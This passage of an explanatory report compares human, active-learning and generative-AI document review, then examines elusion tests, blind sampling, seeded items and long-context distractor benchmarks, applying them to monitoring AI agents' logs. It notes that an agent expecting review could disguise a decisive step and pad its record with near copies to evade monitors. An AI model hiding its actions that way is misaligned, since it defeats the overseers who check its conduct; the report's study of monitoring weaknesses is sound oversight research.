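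Because of the software, people on the two teams had to look at an average of only 1.9% of the collection for each request. Waterloo's reviewers spent about 30 hours on each of their four requests, and they averaged three seconds to judge each document the learning software showed them.

Cormack helped to produce Waterloo's entry, and the study covers only the two of eleven teams that seemed most likely to beat manual review. It is therefore good evidence that software-assisted review can do at least as well as exhaustive reading, but it can't show how often that happens in practice.

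Grossman and Cormack also examined 211 relevant documents that professional readers had marked as irrelevant. They judged 65% of these relevant on any reasonable reading, 31% relevant under the written guidelines, and only 4% debatable. For example, one reader had marked an email containing the line "I'll be shredding 'till 11am" as irrelevant to a request about destroying documents.

That email would interest almost any investigator, but the reader missed it even though its text was on the screen. Relevant documents were also more common in the samples than in the full collection, where Grossman and Cormack suspect readers would have missed even more. The experiments on rare targets would suggest the same.

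### Generative AI against active learning

These studies predate modern language models, and the methods they tested are now standard. Practitioners told PLC Magazine (2026) that continuous active learning had become almost routine in large English cases. *AI and the evolution of document review and production* (McQuillen and McCann, 2026) calls it the gold standard for a review that has to satisfy a court.

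Generative AI tools instead judge each document against written instructions. Journal of Technology Law & Policy's *13th Annual UF Law E-Discovery Conference* (2026) describes the usual steps. Lawyers write a prompt that defines what is responsive, test it on a small sample and revise it where the model makes mistakes. They then measure its performance on a random sample and, if the results are good enough, run it on the whole collection. In principle, such a tool could recognise a decisive document unlike any that reviewers have already marked, which is a kind of document active learning is weak at finding.

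In June 2026, Robert Keeling and colleagues at the law firm Redgrave published a direct comparison of human and machine reviewers. They used 45,004 documents from a public archive of the opioid industry's papers, which includes 1.4 million documents from the drug maker Mallinckrodt, according to UCSF's *Opioid Industry Archive Releases 1.4M Documents from Leading Opioid Maker* (2022). A document that only discussed opioid sales did not count as responsive. It had to contain evidence that the company had complied with, violated or recklessly disregarded federal rules on drug marketing and controlled substances.

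One review used aiR for Review, a generative AI tool from the company Relativity. In the other, a 24-person team read documents in the order suggested by Relativity's active-learning software. The team did not know it was taking part in a study, according to *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026), a statement from Cimplifi, the company that ran this review. As a benchmark, a legal expert read a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing either review's results, and marked 73 as responsive.

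| | Generative AI | Active learning with a human team |
|---|---|---|
| Recall (95% confidence interval) | 87.7% (77.9–94.2%) | 64.4% (52.3–75.3%) |
| Precision (95% confidence interval) | 28.6% (22.8–35.0%) | 39.2% (30.4–48.4%) |
| Human time | about 18 hours | about 1,123 hours |

The hours come from Keeling's *Results Are In*, an account on Relativity's own blog. The confidence intervals, which show how far off the figures could plausibly be because of chance in sampling, are wide because recall was calculated from only 73 documents. The AI tool found 64 of them and the human team found 47.

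In *Gen AI TAR*, an independent commentary, Cameron calls the study serious work and notes that it counted close calls against the AI. But Cameron also objects that everything depends on one expert, who changed some of his decisions after reading the AI's reasoning. The human team's own quality check had failed to reveal how much the team was missing.

A second study by Keeling and three other colleagues, published in the Journal of Technology Law & Policy, tested the same tool on 1,600 documents from a client's real legal matter and compared its decisions with those of human reviewers. Recall was 83.9%, close to the Redgrave figure, and precision was 84.7%, much higher than in Redgrave. Results varied by document type, and the tool was less consistent at identifying which issues in the case a document concerned.

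### Did the two workflows do the same task?

Redgrave shared its data with outside researchers, and Cormack and Grossman (2026) argued in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* that the headline comparison was unfair. In the generative AI review, every document the tool flagged counted as found. In the active-learning review, a document counted only if the software offered it and a human reviewer then marked it as responsive. Those reviewers rejected 34% of the documents the expert considered responsive, so recall in that workflow could not have exceeded about 66%, however good the software was.

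Cormack and Grossman therefore compared the two tools on the same task, first with the human reviewers making the final decision and then without them.

| Who makes the final decision | Recall with generative AI | Recall with active learning |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 59.5% | 64% |
| The software alone | 88% | 97.2% |

Generative AI has no advantage in recall in either row. With human reviewers, the tools differ by three or four of the expert's 73 documents, which is too few to show that either tool is better.

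The 97.2% figure needs more caution because it appears to count every document the active-learning software had shown the reviewers, which was 34,409 out of 45,004, or 76% of the collection. A random selection of that size would have found about 76% of the responsive documents. The generative AI tool found 88% of them while flagging only about 22% of the collection. Cormack and Grossman accept that using active learning in this way would probably cost too much to be reasonable.

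Better evidence comes from a method called scalable continuous active learning (S-CAL), which learns from a fixed number of human decisions and then scores the remaining documents by itself. After learning from 2,000 of the human team's decisions, S-CAL roughly matched the generative AI tool at both of the tool's settings. S-CAL can also be set to any balance between recall and precision. After less than an hour of preparation, it would need only seconds of computing to score all 1.4 million Mallinckrodt documents.

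At the Redgrave team's pace, S-CAL's 2,000 decisions would take reviewers roughly 50 to 65 hours, while the AI review took 18 hours of a lawyer's time. Nobody can compare the full costs, because Relativity declined to say what it charges for use beyond a subscriber's allowance.

Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Relativity sells the AI tool and published Keeling's account, while Cormack and Grossman developed the learning methods they recommend. Even so, the reanalysis makes a convincing case that most of the 23-point gap came from the human reviewers, not from the AI tool being better at finding documents. It doesn't show that generative AI is worse. Both analyses rest on one case, one review team and one set of prompts. The opioid litigation is also very well known, and either tool might do worse on an obscure dispute.

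The result also matters for AI oversight, where a person often checks what a monitor flags. In the Redgrave study, the software showed reviewers 97% of the responsive documents, and they rejected about a third. If the human team had also checked the AI tool's finds, recall would have fallen from 88% to 59.5%. Adding a human check to a good monitor can therefore lower the chance of catching something if the person can dismiss an alert for good.

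### How often do reviewers agree?

Some of those rejections were probably reasonable, because competent people often disagree about relevance. Researchers measure agreement by overlap, also called the Jaccard index, which is the number of documents that both reviewers mark as relevant divided by the number that at least one marks. In the sample of 1,000, the Redgrave expert marked 73 documents and the human team about 124. Both marked about 48 of the same documents, and at least one marked 149, so the overlap was 48 ÷ 149, or 0.32.

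| Who is compared | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Expert and human team | 0.32 |
| Expert and S-CAL | 0.36 |
| Expert and generative AI, broad setting | 0.28 |
| Expert and generative AI, strict setting | 0.42 |
| Professional reviewers in earlier studies | 0.16–0.35 |
| One expert judging the same documents twice | 0.60–0.81 |

At its strict setting, the generative AI tool agreed with the expert more than the human team did. S-CAL also agreed with the expert slightly more than the human team whose decisions it had learned from. This may be because learning from many decisions averages out some individual mistakes.

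Low overlap between reviewers' judgments limits the recall anyone can expect. Ellen Voorhees measured agreement among professional analysts in 2000 and put the practical ceiling at 65% recall with 65% precision, the level at which people agree with one another. All the software-assisted reviews of the Enron emails beat that combination. Their teams could ask the senior lawyer what counted as relevant while they worked, which suggests that part of the ceiling comes from vague instructions.

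This kind of disagreement may be a smaller problem in agents' logs, because it is easier to agree that an agent copied a customer database to an outside address than that an email shows reckless disregard of marketing rules. Reviewers might still disagree about whether somebody had authorised the copying. They could also simply overlook evidence in any kind of record, as happened with the email about shredding.

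### What happens when the collection grows?

In the STAIRS study, recall was lower in a larger collection. Volume should be less of a problem for active learning. Cormack and Grossman argue that the review effort it requires depends mainly on the number of responsive documents, so adding mostly irrelevant material would increase that effort only slightly. This agrees with the ranking model in the previous section, where volume alone did limited damage. The effort would rise steeply if the added documents had as high a proportion of responsive documents as the original collection.

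Keeling blames the AI tool's low precision on the small share of responsive documents, which was 7.3% in the expert's sample. Cormack and Grossman doubt this explanation. Relevant documents were much rarer in the Enron collection, at a median of 0.6% per request, yet the software-assisted reviews all had precision of at least 69%. A small share of responsive documents does reduce precision, but false-alarm rates also differ between methods and between requests. The opioid archive contained many documents about sales and promotion that came close to the legal standard without meeting it, and these near misses may have caused more false alarms than the small share of responsive documents did.

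Large collections also lead parties back to keyword searches. Holland & Knight (2026) reports a US case in which the defendant planned to use aiR for Review, and the court let it narrow the collection with search terms first. Two of the 19 people whose files were at issue had about 800 gigabytes of data between them, and the court thought that running the AI on everything would be too burdensome. Filtering first may be sensible, but overall recall is then the product of the recall at each stage. If the search terms let through 70% of the responsive documents and the AI finds 88% of those, overall recall is about 62%.

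### What does average recall mean for one decisive document?

Recall counts every relevant document equally, but according to Blair, the lawyers in the STAIRS study wanted 75% of the relevant documents and 100% of the vital ones. Important documents may be easier to find than average if they are explicit, or harder if their writers had reason to be discreet.

Average recall can also hide large differences in how hard documents are to find. Suppose that nine in ten responsive documents are easy to find and the rest are hard, and that a tool finds 95% of the easy ones but only 23% of the hard ones. Its average recall is 88%, the same as in the Redgrave study, but it would probably miss a decisive document that was hard to find. Recall varies at least this widely between real requests. The same STAIRS searchers had recall of 79% on one request and 3% on another.

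Repetition gives lawyers some protection. If three documents contain the same evidence, a review with 64% recall has about a 95% chance of finding at least one, provided that it is equally likely to find each and its misses are independent. The misses may well not be independent, because colleagues who all use the same odd name for something can make all their documents hard to find.

Nobody wrote these documents to defeat the software that later searched them. Even so, euphemism, slang and misspelling hid documents from a keyword search, and the AI tool returned about five false alarms, ordinary business papers about opioid sales, for every two responsive documents. A person or an AI agent who expected a review could deliberately choose the wording of the decisive item and add similar but irrelevant documents. This would probably make the item harder to find than these averages suggest.

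## How can reviewers know what they have missed?

The recall figures in the previous section came from studies that checked the review against an independent reading. Most reviews end with a weaker check. The team stops when relevant documents become scarce, then reads a random sample of the documents it set aside. This sample can show that the team hasn't missed many relevant documents, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the team has missed just one.

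### The elusion test

Suppose a review has found 1,000 relevant documents and set aside 100,000 as irrelevant. In an elusion test, the team reads a random sample of the set-aside documents, say 1,500. Suppose it finds none that are relevant. If a share p of the set-aside pile were relevant, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)^1,500. That probability is 5% when p is about 0.2%, and lower when p is higher. The team can therefore say with 95% confidence that no more than about 0.2% of the pile, or 200 documents, is relevant.

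In the worst case that fits this result, the team has found 1,000 of 1,200 relevant documents, so its recall is at least 83%. This minimum depends heavily on how many relevant documents the team found. If it had found only 100, the same empty sample would guarantee a recall of 33% (100 of 300), and if it had found ten, about 5%.

A low elusion rate, the share of set-aside documents that are relevant, therefore means little by itself. In *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, Grossman and Cormack (2020) imagine a review that marks every document irrelevant in a collection where 1% are relevant. Its elusion rate is only 1%, even though it has found nothing. They also imagine asking 2,400 Canadians whether they received a cancer diagnosis that day. Probably none did, but that result is consistent with any national total from zero to 57,000 diagnoses.

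### Ruling out a single missed item

If only one of the 100,000 documents is relevant, a sample of 1,500 has a 98.5% chance of missing it. The team would have to read 95,000 documents to cut that chance to 5%. The table shows how many documents the team would have to read to meet other targets, assuming it finds nothing relevant in the sample.

| To be 95% confident of having missed fewer than | Documents to read out of 100,000 |
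|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 300 |
| 200 | about 1,500 |
| 10 | about 25,900 |
| 2 | about 77,600 |
| 1 | 95,000 |

*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that a cleverer check can't do much better without extra assumptions. It shows that reading the selected documents, however carefully, gives no upper limit on how much the search missed. The proof compares two collections with identical selected documents. In one, none of the set-aside documents are relevant, and in the other, all of them are. A reviewer who reads only the selected documents can't tell which collection they have, so to be safe they must allow for the whole set-aside pile being relevant. The lawyers in the STAIRS study mistakenly took the high quality of what they had found as a sign that they had found most of the relevant documents.

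They also proved that ruling out m or more missed documents in a pile of N₀ takes on the order of N₀/m readings. Suppose the pile is clean and a reviewer passes it after reading T documents. Now suppose someone had hidden m relevant documents at random places in it. The chance that the reviewer's T documents include any of them is at most m × T/N₀. If they include none, the reviewer sees exactly what they would have seen in the clean pile and passes it by mistake. Keeping the chance of this mistake below 5% requires T to be at least 0.95 × N₀/m. Choosing each document based on the previous ones doesn't help, because in a clean pile every answer is "not relevant" and gives no clue about where to look next.

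For a single missed document, this minimum is 95% of the pile, which is exactly what simple random sampling needs. When more documents have been missed, random sampling needs up to about three times the minimum.

The result means that padding is more effective than the ranking calculations suggested. A good ranking can bring a decisive item to the top of a record that has grown a hundredfold. But if the ranking finds nothing, a reviewer who wants proof that nothing is there has to read a hundred times as much.

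The proofs assume that whoever reads the sample recognises every relevant document in it. If the reader recognises only 70% of them, finding none in the sample of 1,500 is consistent with about 285 missed documents instead of 200. Even after reading the entire pile, such a reader would have a 30% chance of overlooking a single decisive item, so no amount of sampling would give 95% confidence that the pile doesn't contain one. The guarantee also requires the team to settle on its search before anyone sees the sample's results. If the team uses missed documents found in the sample to improve its search, it needs a fresh sample to test the new search.

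### What an empty search is worth

Reviewers can learn more while reading fewer documents if they trust a ranking of which ones are most likely to matter. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (Fletcher and Stevenson, 2026) considers a patent examiner who needs only one earlier description of an invention to reject an application. Finding nothing in the documents most likely to contain such a description is strong evidence that none exists, while an unsuccessful search of unlikely documents provides only weak evidence.

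By Bayes' theorem, if b is the reviewer's initial belief that the item exists, and M is the chance that the search would miss an item that does exist, the belief after an empty search is

b × M ÷ (b × M + 1 − b)

If a reviewer thinks there is a 50% chance that the million-step log contains a decisive step, reading 500 random steps and finding nothing leaves that estimate at almost exactly 50%. Finding nothing in the top 500 steps of a ranking that would catch the decisive step 76% of the time lowers it to 19%.

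This doesn't contradict the theorems, because the reviewer has added an assumption about where the item is likely to be. The 76% figure has to be right for this particular item. Fletcher and Stevenson estimate such probabilities from earlier searches, which are a poor guide if somebody has disguised the item.

### A check that gave 100% when recall was 64%

The human team in the Redgrave study also ran an elusion test. It found no responsive documents in its sample, and the software reported a recall of 100%. The expert's blind reading of a random sample from the whole collection put the team's recall at 64%.

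The two figures cover different sets of documents, according to a passage from the study quoted in *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, from ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists. An active-learning review rejects documents in two ways. The software never shows some of them to anyone, and reviewers read others and mark them as not responsive. The elusion test samples only the documents that nobody has seen. *Project Validation Statistics*, a help page from the software's maker, Relativity, likewise defines the elusion rate as a figure for the uncoded, low-ranking documents.

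The team missed 26 of the expert's 73 responsive documents. By the figures in Cormack and Grossman's reanalysis, the software had shown the team all but about two of those 26, and only those two were in the pile that the elusion test examined.

The software also learned from the reviewers' mistakes. When a reviewer wrongly rejected a document, the software treated the rejection as correct and would have tended to rank similar documents lower. Some of those may have ended up in the unseen pile, where an elusion test could in principle find them. But if the same reviewers read the test sample, they may reject these documents for the same reason they rejected the earlier ones.

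Cameron remarks that a review that missed more than a third of the responsive documents had passed a check that courts have long accepted, and that the check was done correctly. Some of those misses may have been reasonable disagreements with the expert, but the gap between 100% and 64% is much too large for a small sample to explain.

The same thing could happen with AI agents. If a monitor flags a step and a tired reviewer dismisses the alert, a later sample of unflagged steps will never include that step. The check would show that the monitor works well, even if a reviewer had dismissed the decisive alert.

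ACEDS gives a hypothetical example of how far such errors can shift the result. A team has marked 250,000 of 5 million documents as responsive, rejected 750,000, and left 4 million unseen. A second reader then samples all three groups.

| Group | Documents | Responsive in sample | Estimated responsive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked responsive | 250,000 | 450 of 500 | 225,000 |
| Rejected by reviewers | 750,000 | 200 of 500 | 300,000 |
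| Never shown to anyone | 4,000,000 | 40 of 2,000 | 80,000 |

An elusion test uses only the bottom row and assumes the reviewers' decisions are correct, which gives an estimated recall of 250,000 ÷ 330,000, or 76%. Using all three samples gives an estimate of 225,000 ÷ 605,000, or 37%.

Differences of this kind appeared in an Irish lawsuit over the failure of an insurance company. In *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review*, O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues (2024) had ten barristers review 169,000 documents from the case. The researchers measured one commercial tool's recall with both an elusion test and a blind sample of the whole process. The elusion test gave a figure 16 to 36 percentage points higher than the blind sample on five topics, and a lower figure on a sixth.

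The recall estimate depended heavily on who read the elusion sample. On one topic, estimated recall was 91% from the original reviewers' reading, 40% from an independent reviewer's reading of the same sample, and 55% from the blind sample of the whole process. When relevant documents are this rare in a sample, changing the decision on a few of them changes the estimate greatly. The original reviewers also knew that the documents were supposed to be irrelevant, which may have made them quicker to reject them.

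Grossman and Cormack, who are among the paper's authors, had a competing tool, so they had an interest in showing that the commercial tool's recall was lower than its makers' test suggested. But the two readings of the same sample differ regardless of which tool was better. An ACEDS article by a consultant to plaintiffs' lawyers reports that judges in two large US cases, one over Uber and one over insulin prices, have refused to let defendants rely on elusion samples alone.

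### Did the AI correct the expert or persuade him?

Every method so far uses someone's judgement as the standard, but in the Redgrave study the expert who provided that standard changed some of his decisions. After he finished his blind reading, the researchers gave him 151 documents that he had marked as not responsive but the AI tool had flagged. This time he could see the AI's reasoning and the passages it cited. He changed ten to responsive and six to borderline, and kept his original decision on the other 135.

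Keeling thinks the AI corrected the expert by drawing his attention to evidence he had overlooked, and notes that he was free to disagree and usually did. If so, the expert had missed at least ten of 83 responsive documents, or 12%. Cameron suggests that fluent, well-cited reasoning may instead have persuaded the expert in close cases. No second expert judged the ten documents, so nobody can tell which explanation is right, and each may be right about some of them.

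The expert also saw no arguments against the 73 documents he had marked as responsive, so his decisions could change only in the AI's favour. Counting the ten changes would raise the AI's recall from 88% to 89% and its precision from 29% to about 33%. Cameron proposes running the experiment in both directions, with an independent expert to judge the results.

For oversight, whether an explanation corrects reviewers or only persuades them matters more than these small changes in the scores. An explanation can help a reviewer recognise a decisive item, but an equally fluent one could lead the reviewer to dismiss it. If reviewers make a blind judgement first, as this expert did, there is at least a record of what they thought before they read the AI's argument.

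### Sampling the whole process blind

Blind sampling of everything, including what reviewers have already rejected, would have exposed the problem in the Redgrave review. Grossman and Cormack's model protocol takes 400 documents that the team marked as responsive, 400 that reviewers rejected and 1,600 that the software never showed them. If the team first narrowed the collection with search terms, the protocol adds 1,600 documents that those terms excluded. An expert then reads the shuffled samples without knowing where any document came from or what anyone decided about it.

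The protocol therefore measures the people and the software together, and comparing the samples shows where documents are getting lost. At 2,400 documents, it requires about as much reading as a typical elusion test. For agents' logs, the equivalent would be to give a fresh reader a mix of steps that the monitor passed, alerts that reviewers dismissed and alerts that they confirmed.

A sample can't rule out a single missed item. Grossman and Cormack warn that most responsive documents resemble one another and may matter little, while a few may be unlike the rest and very important. A review that systematically misses those few is inadequate, however high its recall. They recommend extra searches of the rejected documents, aimed at the kinds of evidence the first search was most likely to miss. These searches work only if someone can guess what that evidence would look like.

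### Comparing two independent reviews

A second team can search the same record without seeing the first team's results. Reviewers can then use the overlap between the two sets of results to estimate what both teams missed. This method is called capture-recapture, and ecologists use it to count wild animals. Suppose one team finds 600 relevant documents, the other finds 500, and 400 are in both sets. The second team found 400 of the first team's 600, so its recall seems to be about two-thirds. If its 500 documents are two-thirds of the total, the total is 750. Together the teams found 700 different documents, which leaves about 50 that neither found.

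The estimate assumes that a document one team misses is no harder than average for the other to find. Suppose two teams each search a collection with 900 easy and 100 hard documents, with the same success rates as the tool in the earlier example (95% for easy documents and 23% for hard ones). Each finds about 878, and about 818 are in both sets. The method then estimates that about four relevant documents remain, but about 62 do, and 59 of them are hard ones. A deliberately disguised item is likely to belong to the hard group. The estimate would also be falsely reassuring if the two teams were replaced by two AI models that make the same mistakes.

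Disagreement about what counts as relevant causes the opposite error, making the estimate too high. For the Redgrave expert and the human team, capture-recapture would give a total of about 189 (73 × 124 ÷ 48), which is 40 more than they marked between them. But much of their disagreement was probably about the legal standard.

Grossman and Cormack suggest a different use of a second team, in which two equally qualified teams would read the same validation sample. One team's decisions would serve as the standard, and the other's would show how well a competent reviewer does against it. If the original review does at least as well as the second team, those who ran it can reasonably claim that it matched a full manual review. In 2020 Grossman and Cormack knew of nobody who had tried this.

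None of this gives an estimate for a unique decisive item, because two teams that both miss it have no overlap to compare. A second search still improves the chance of finding it. If two independent reviews each have a 64% chance of finding the item, the chance that at least one does is 87%, or less if they tend to miss the same things.

### Planting items to see whether reviewers find them

Seeded items are known relevant items that someone plants in the record to see how many the review finds. For example, a tester might add steps to the reviewers' copy of the agent's log that show the agent sending confidential files to an outside address. The seeds pass through the same monitor, alert queue and human check as everything else, so they test all three at once.

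The number of seeds needed doesn't depend on the length of the record. If testers plant 59 seeds and reviewers find them all, the testers can be 95% confident that the review catches at least 95% of similar items. If that review finds no decisive item, a reviewer who began with a 50% belief that one existed could lower it to about 5%. Seeding takes much less work than an elusion test because it assumes that the real item is about as easy to find as the seeds.

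Airports have long used this method to test baggage screeners. Threat image projection inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag during normal work. The system records whether the screener reports it, then tells them it was a test. In 2005, Franziska Hofer and Adrian Schwaninger studied data from these systems and recommended combining many results before judging a screener, and using a large library of images that represents the real threats. They also advised accounting for difficulty, because a weapon is harder to recognise from an unusual angle, behind other objects or in a cluttered bag. A screener who scores well on clear images could therefore still do poorly on difficult ones.

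Seeds can also give misleading results if they are too common. People find a larger share of targets when targets appear often, so a test that puts 50 seeds in a queue of 500 alerts overstates how much reviewers normally find. Seeds should therefore be rare, arrive during ordinary work and look like the rest of the record. If reviewers can recognise a planted item by its date or formatting, their score doesn't measure how well they find real ones.

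The most serious problem arises when a seed is easier to find than real evidence. A tester who writes a seed knows why it matters and may make it too explicit, for example by writing an email that mentions an "accident" when the people involved would have called it an "unfortunate situation". If a review catches 95% of such seeds but only 23% of disguised items, a reviewer who estimates a 5% chance that a decisive item remains should put the chance at about 44%.

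Testers can reduce this problem by writing seeds of different difficulty and reporting recall separately for the hardest ones. Past incidents also make good seeds, because nobody designed them for the test. Anthropic ran its new monitors on its own incidents and found a weakness that simple seeds with openly malicious steps would probably not have revealed.

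## Do language models overlook what matters in long inputs?

Developers test how language models read long inputs by planting a known fact in a long text and asking the model about it, much as testers seed a record. The best models of 2026 pass such tests almost perfectly on inputs of up to a million tokens. They are likely to do much worse when the text contains near copies of the item they are asked to find, or when the answer depends on many scattered facts. A padded record may present both difficulties.

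### The needle test

In the original needle test, from 2023, the tester hides one sentence (the needle) in a long stretch of unrelated text (the haystack). *Context Rot* (2025), a report from Chroma, a company that works on search for AI applications, gives an example. The tester asks for the best writing advice the narrator got from a college classmate, and the needle is a sentence saying that this advice was to write every week. The question and the needle share most of their important words, and nothing else in the text answers the question.

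This is the easy case because the question tells the model what to look for. An equivalent question about the agent's log would be "At which step did the agent copy the customer database to an outside address?", which someone would ask only if they already suspected that it had.

Later tests made the needle harder to recognise. In NoLiMa, from 2025, a model must identify which character has been to Helsinki when the only clue is that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. The model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki. Chroma tested 18 models of that time and found that scores fell faster with length when the needle resembled the question less. It also added distractors. When the needle was a classmate's best advice, for example, the distractors included the same classmate's worst advice and a professor's best advice. One distractor lowered scores, four lowered them further, and the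 damage grew with length. RULER, from 2024, used several needles and chains of linked facts, and showed that models could handle much less text than their developers advertised. Newer models have replaced all the models tested, so the old scores matter little now.

### Scores near a million tokens

Developers now report MRCR v2 (multi-round co-reference resolution) more often than any other test for long inputs. The input is a long conversation in which a user makes the same request several times, such as for a poem on one subject, and gets a different reply each time. The model then has to reproduce one particular reply, such as the third. The usual version has eight identical requests, so seven of the replies are distractors. Arjmandi (2026) explains in *Distractor-Aware Truncation* that software scores the answer by how closely its text matches the right reply. A score of 98% is therefore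 an average similarity, not the share of questions the model got right.

| Model | 256,000–512,000 tokens | 512,000–1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.5% | 36.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 26.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.5% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% | 73.8% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 66.3% | 55.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 96.3% |
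| Muse Spark 1.3 | 98.5% | 98.1% |

In the first half of 2026, scores on inputs of about a million tokens ranged from 26% to 78%. The Opus 4.6 score comes from Aigazine, and the scores for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.7 come from CodingFleet, which cites OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5. By September, the best scores were close to perfect. OpenAI reports 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra, and Meta's page for Muse Spark 1.3 gives 98.1%.

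*Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) warns that scores from different sources are hard to compare because developers let their models reason for different lengths of time. This may partly explain why Opus 4.7 appears to score less than half as high as the older Opus 4.6. Meta also ran Muse Spark 1.3 at a higher reasoning setting than Muse Spark 1.2. But OpenAI reports each model's best score at any setting, so the rise in its models' scores from 73.8% to 96.3% is unlikely to come from a change of settings.

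On this task, the harm from length has almost disappeared for inputs of up to a million tokens. GPT-5.4 scored 97% on inputs of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens and 37% on the longest inputs, whereas Muse Spark 1.3 scored about the same in the two longest ranges. However, the task still specifies which item to find, and the only distractors are the other replies to the same request.

### Is the problem length or competition?

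A longer text usually contains more material that resembles the needle and competes with it, so most early tests increased length and competition together. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) separated the two. Each test text contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended with a request for the river's code. Liu surrounded the sentence either with neutral filler (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence) or with sentences of the same form about other nouns and codes. Liu tested five small open models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters.

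Neutral filler barely reduced accuracy. Four of the five models stayed at 0.96 or higher, and one of them, Qwen2.5-1.5B, did so up to 32,000 tokens. When Liu used sentences of the same form instead, that model's accuracy fell to between 0.11 and 0.21 on texts of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

Most of the loss in accuracy came from sentences that happened to give the river a different code. In texts of up to about 2,000 tokens, accuracy was at least 0.97 when there were no such sentences and between 0.25 and 0.52 when there was at least one. Sentences about other nouns did little harm in these short texts. Nobody can tell from the experiment whether they do more harm in longer texts, because every text of 4,000 tokens or more also contained a different code for the river.

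The low scores are partly due to the test's design. Nothing in the text marked 4821 as the right code, so a model that found every sentence about the river could still only guess. At 32,000 tokens there were about 50 rival codes on average, so a random guess would be right about 2% of the time. A good reviewer who found two log entries giving different destinations for the same transfer would report the contradiction, but models got no credit in Liu's test for reporting contradictions.

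Near copies can also make much stronger models fail when there is only one right answer. Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, gave models about 128,000 tokens of random letter strings and asked them to find the only run of five consecutive strings in alphabetical order. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 97% of the time. They then added eight near misses, each a run of five strings in alphabetical order except for one swapped pair. Opus 4.6's success rate fell to 1% when the near misses were scattered through the text, and no model exceeded 2%. When the same near misses were grouped around the right answer, Opus 4.6 succeeded 98% of the time. Jain and Velingker suspect that the group forms a distinctive region, which the model can find and then check closely.

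The effect was milder in real documents, where Opus 4.6 scored 61% with no near misses, 49% with scattered ones and 93% with grouped ones. Many failures happened because the model reached its limit of 16,000 output tokens while still reasoning. GPT-5.4 did better with a higher limit but was still less accurate on the harder versions than on the basic task. The number of input tokens was a poor guide to difficulty. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 92% to 10% when the text held 60,000 short strings instead of 26,000 longer ones at the same total length.

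### Why a few near copies do so much harm

Language models use a calculation called attention to decide how much each part of the input should influence the next word. Each token gets a score, and the model turns the scores into shares that add up to one. If the evidence has score s* and the other tokens have scores s₁, s₂ and so on, the evidence's share is

e^s* ÷ (e^s* + e^s₁ + e^s₂ + …)

Because attention scores are used as exponents, a token that scores nearly as high as the evidence takes a far larger share of attention than an unrelated one. In Liu's tests, the evidence's share of attention accounted for 35% to 58% of the variation in how badly each model did, while length accounted for only 2% to 8%. Liu didn't change the attention directly, so this is a correlation.

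Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, measured how accuracy depends on the share of distractors. They tested three open models, with 7 to 80 billion parameters, on factual questions with 128,000 tokens of text. One passage contained the answer. The rest were either harmless filler or hard distractors, which were passages on the same subject that did not contain the answer. Accuracy fell steeply as the hard distractors rose from none to 10% of the passages, and much more slowly after that. On one set of questions, the first 10% caused 58% of one model's total loss of accuracy.

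In one of the smaller models studied, a token from a hard distractor counted about 340 times as much in the attention calculation as a token of repetitive filler. At that ratio, hard distractors that make up a tenth of the text account for about 97% of the competition for attention. Removing most of them therefore helps less than one might expect, because the few that remain still account for most of the competition.

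Length mattered in this experiment too. Gao and colleagues removed about 80,000 tokens of random Wikipedia passages from a text that was 80% random passages and 20% hard distractors. This raised accuracy about as much as removing the same amount of hard distractors from a text that was mostly hard distractors. The random passages must therefore have done some harm, unlike Liu's filler. They were real prose that a model could mistake for an answer, and the texts were four times as long as Liu's longest.

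Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, derive a limit for a simplified model of attention. The distractors' scores follow a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and the evidence's score is at most γ. If the model needs at least half of its attention on the evidence to answer correctly, and there are N distractors, its chance of success is at most

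Φ(γ/σ)^N

With γ four standard deviations above the distractors' mean, the limit is 97% for 1,000 distractors, 73% for 10,000 and 4% for 100,000. The calculation is similar to the earlier ranking model for alerts, but the requirement is stricter because a single higher-scoring distractor causes a failure. In the alert model, a team that can check 500 alerts still catches the decisive item if 499 harmless ones score higher.

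The limit is just as sensitive to quality. Raising γ from 4 to about 4.5 standard deviations would bring the limit for 100,000 distractors back to 73%. N counts only material that competes seriously with the evidence, so a long log could have a small N. These percentages are not predictions for any actual model, because real models have many layers of attention and their scores are not independent draws from a bell curve.

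### Do newer models have the same problem?

Irrelevant text seems to do little harm to recent large models. Arjmandi removed up to three-quarters of the text from two tests while keeping everything the models needed. One test hides simple facts about people and objects in prose from old books, and the other asks the model to follow links in a long list. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 scored almost the same with the short texts as with the full ones. The weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 scored 8 and 10 percentage points higher on the hidden-facts test with the short texts.

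Tran and Saparov (2026), in *GraphNIAH*, used a harder task with inputs of up to 922,000 tokens. The input describes scientific papers and lists their references, and the model has to work out whether a chain of citations connects one paper to another. Two models were tested at three lengths. GPT-5.6 Luna stayed between 38% and 44%, while Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 71% at 200,000 tokens to 60% at 922,000. With at most 100 examples per length, the fall could be due to chance, but a test this small could also miss a real decline of that size. The type of distractor made no clear difference for the three models that Tran and Saparov tested.

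| Study | Models | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu | Five open models, up to 3 billion parameters | Neutral filler or rival statements, up to 32,000 tokens | Rivals did nearly all the harm |
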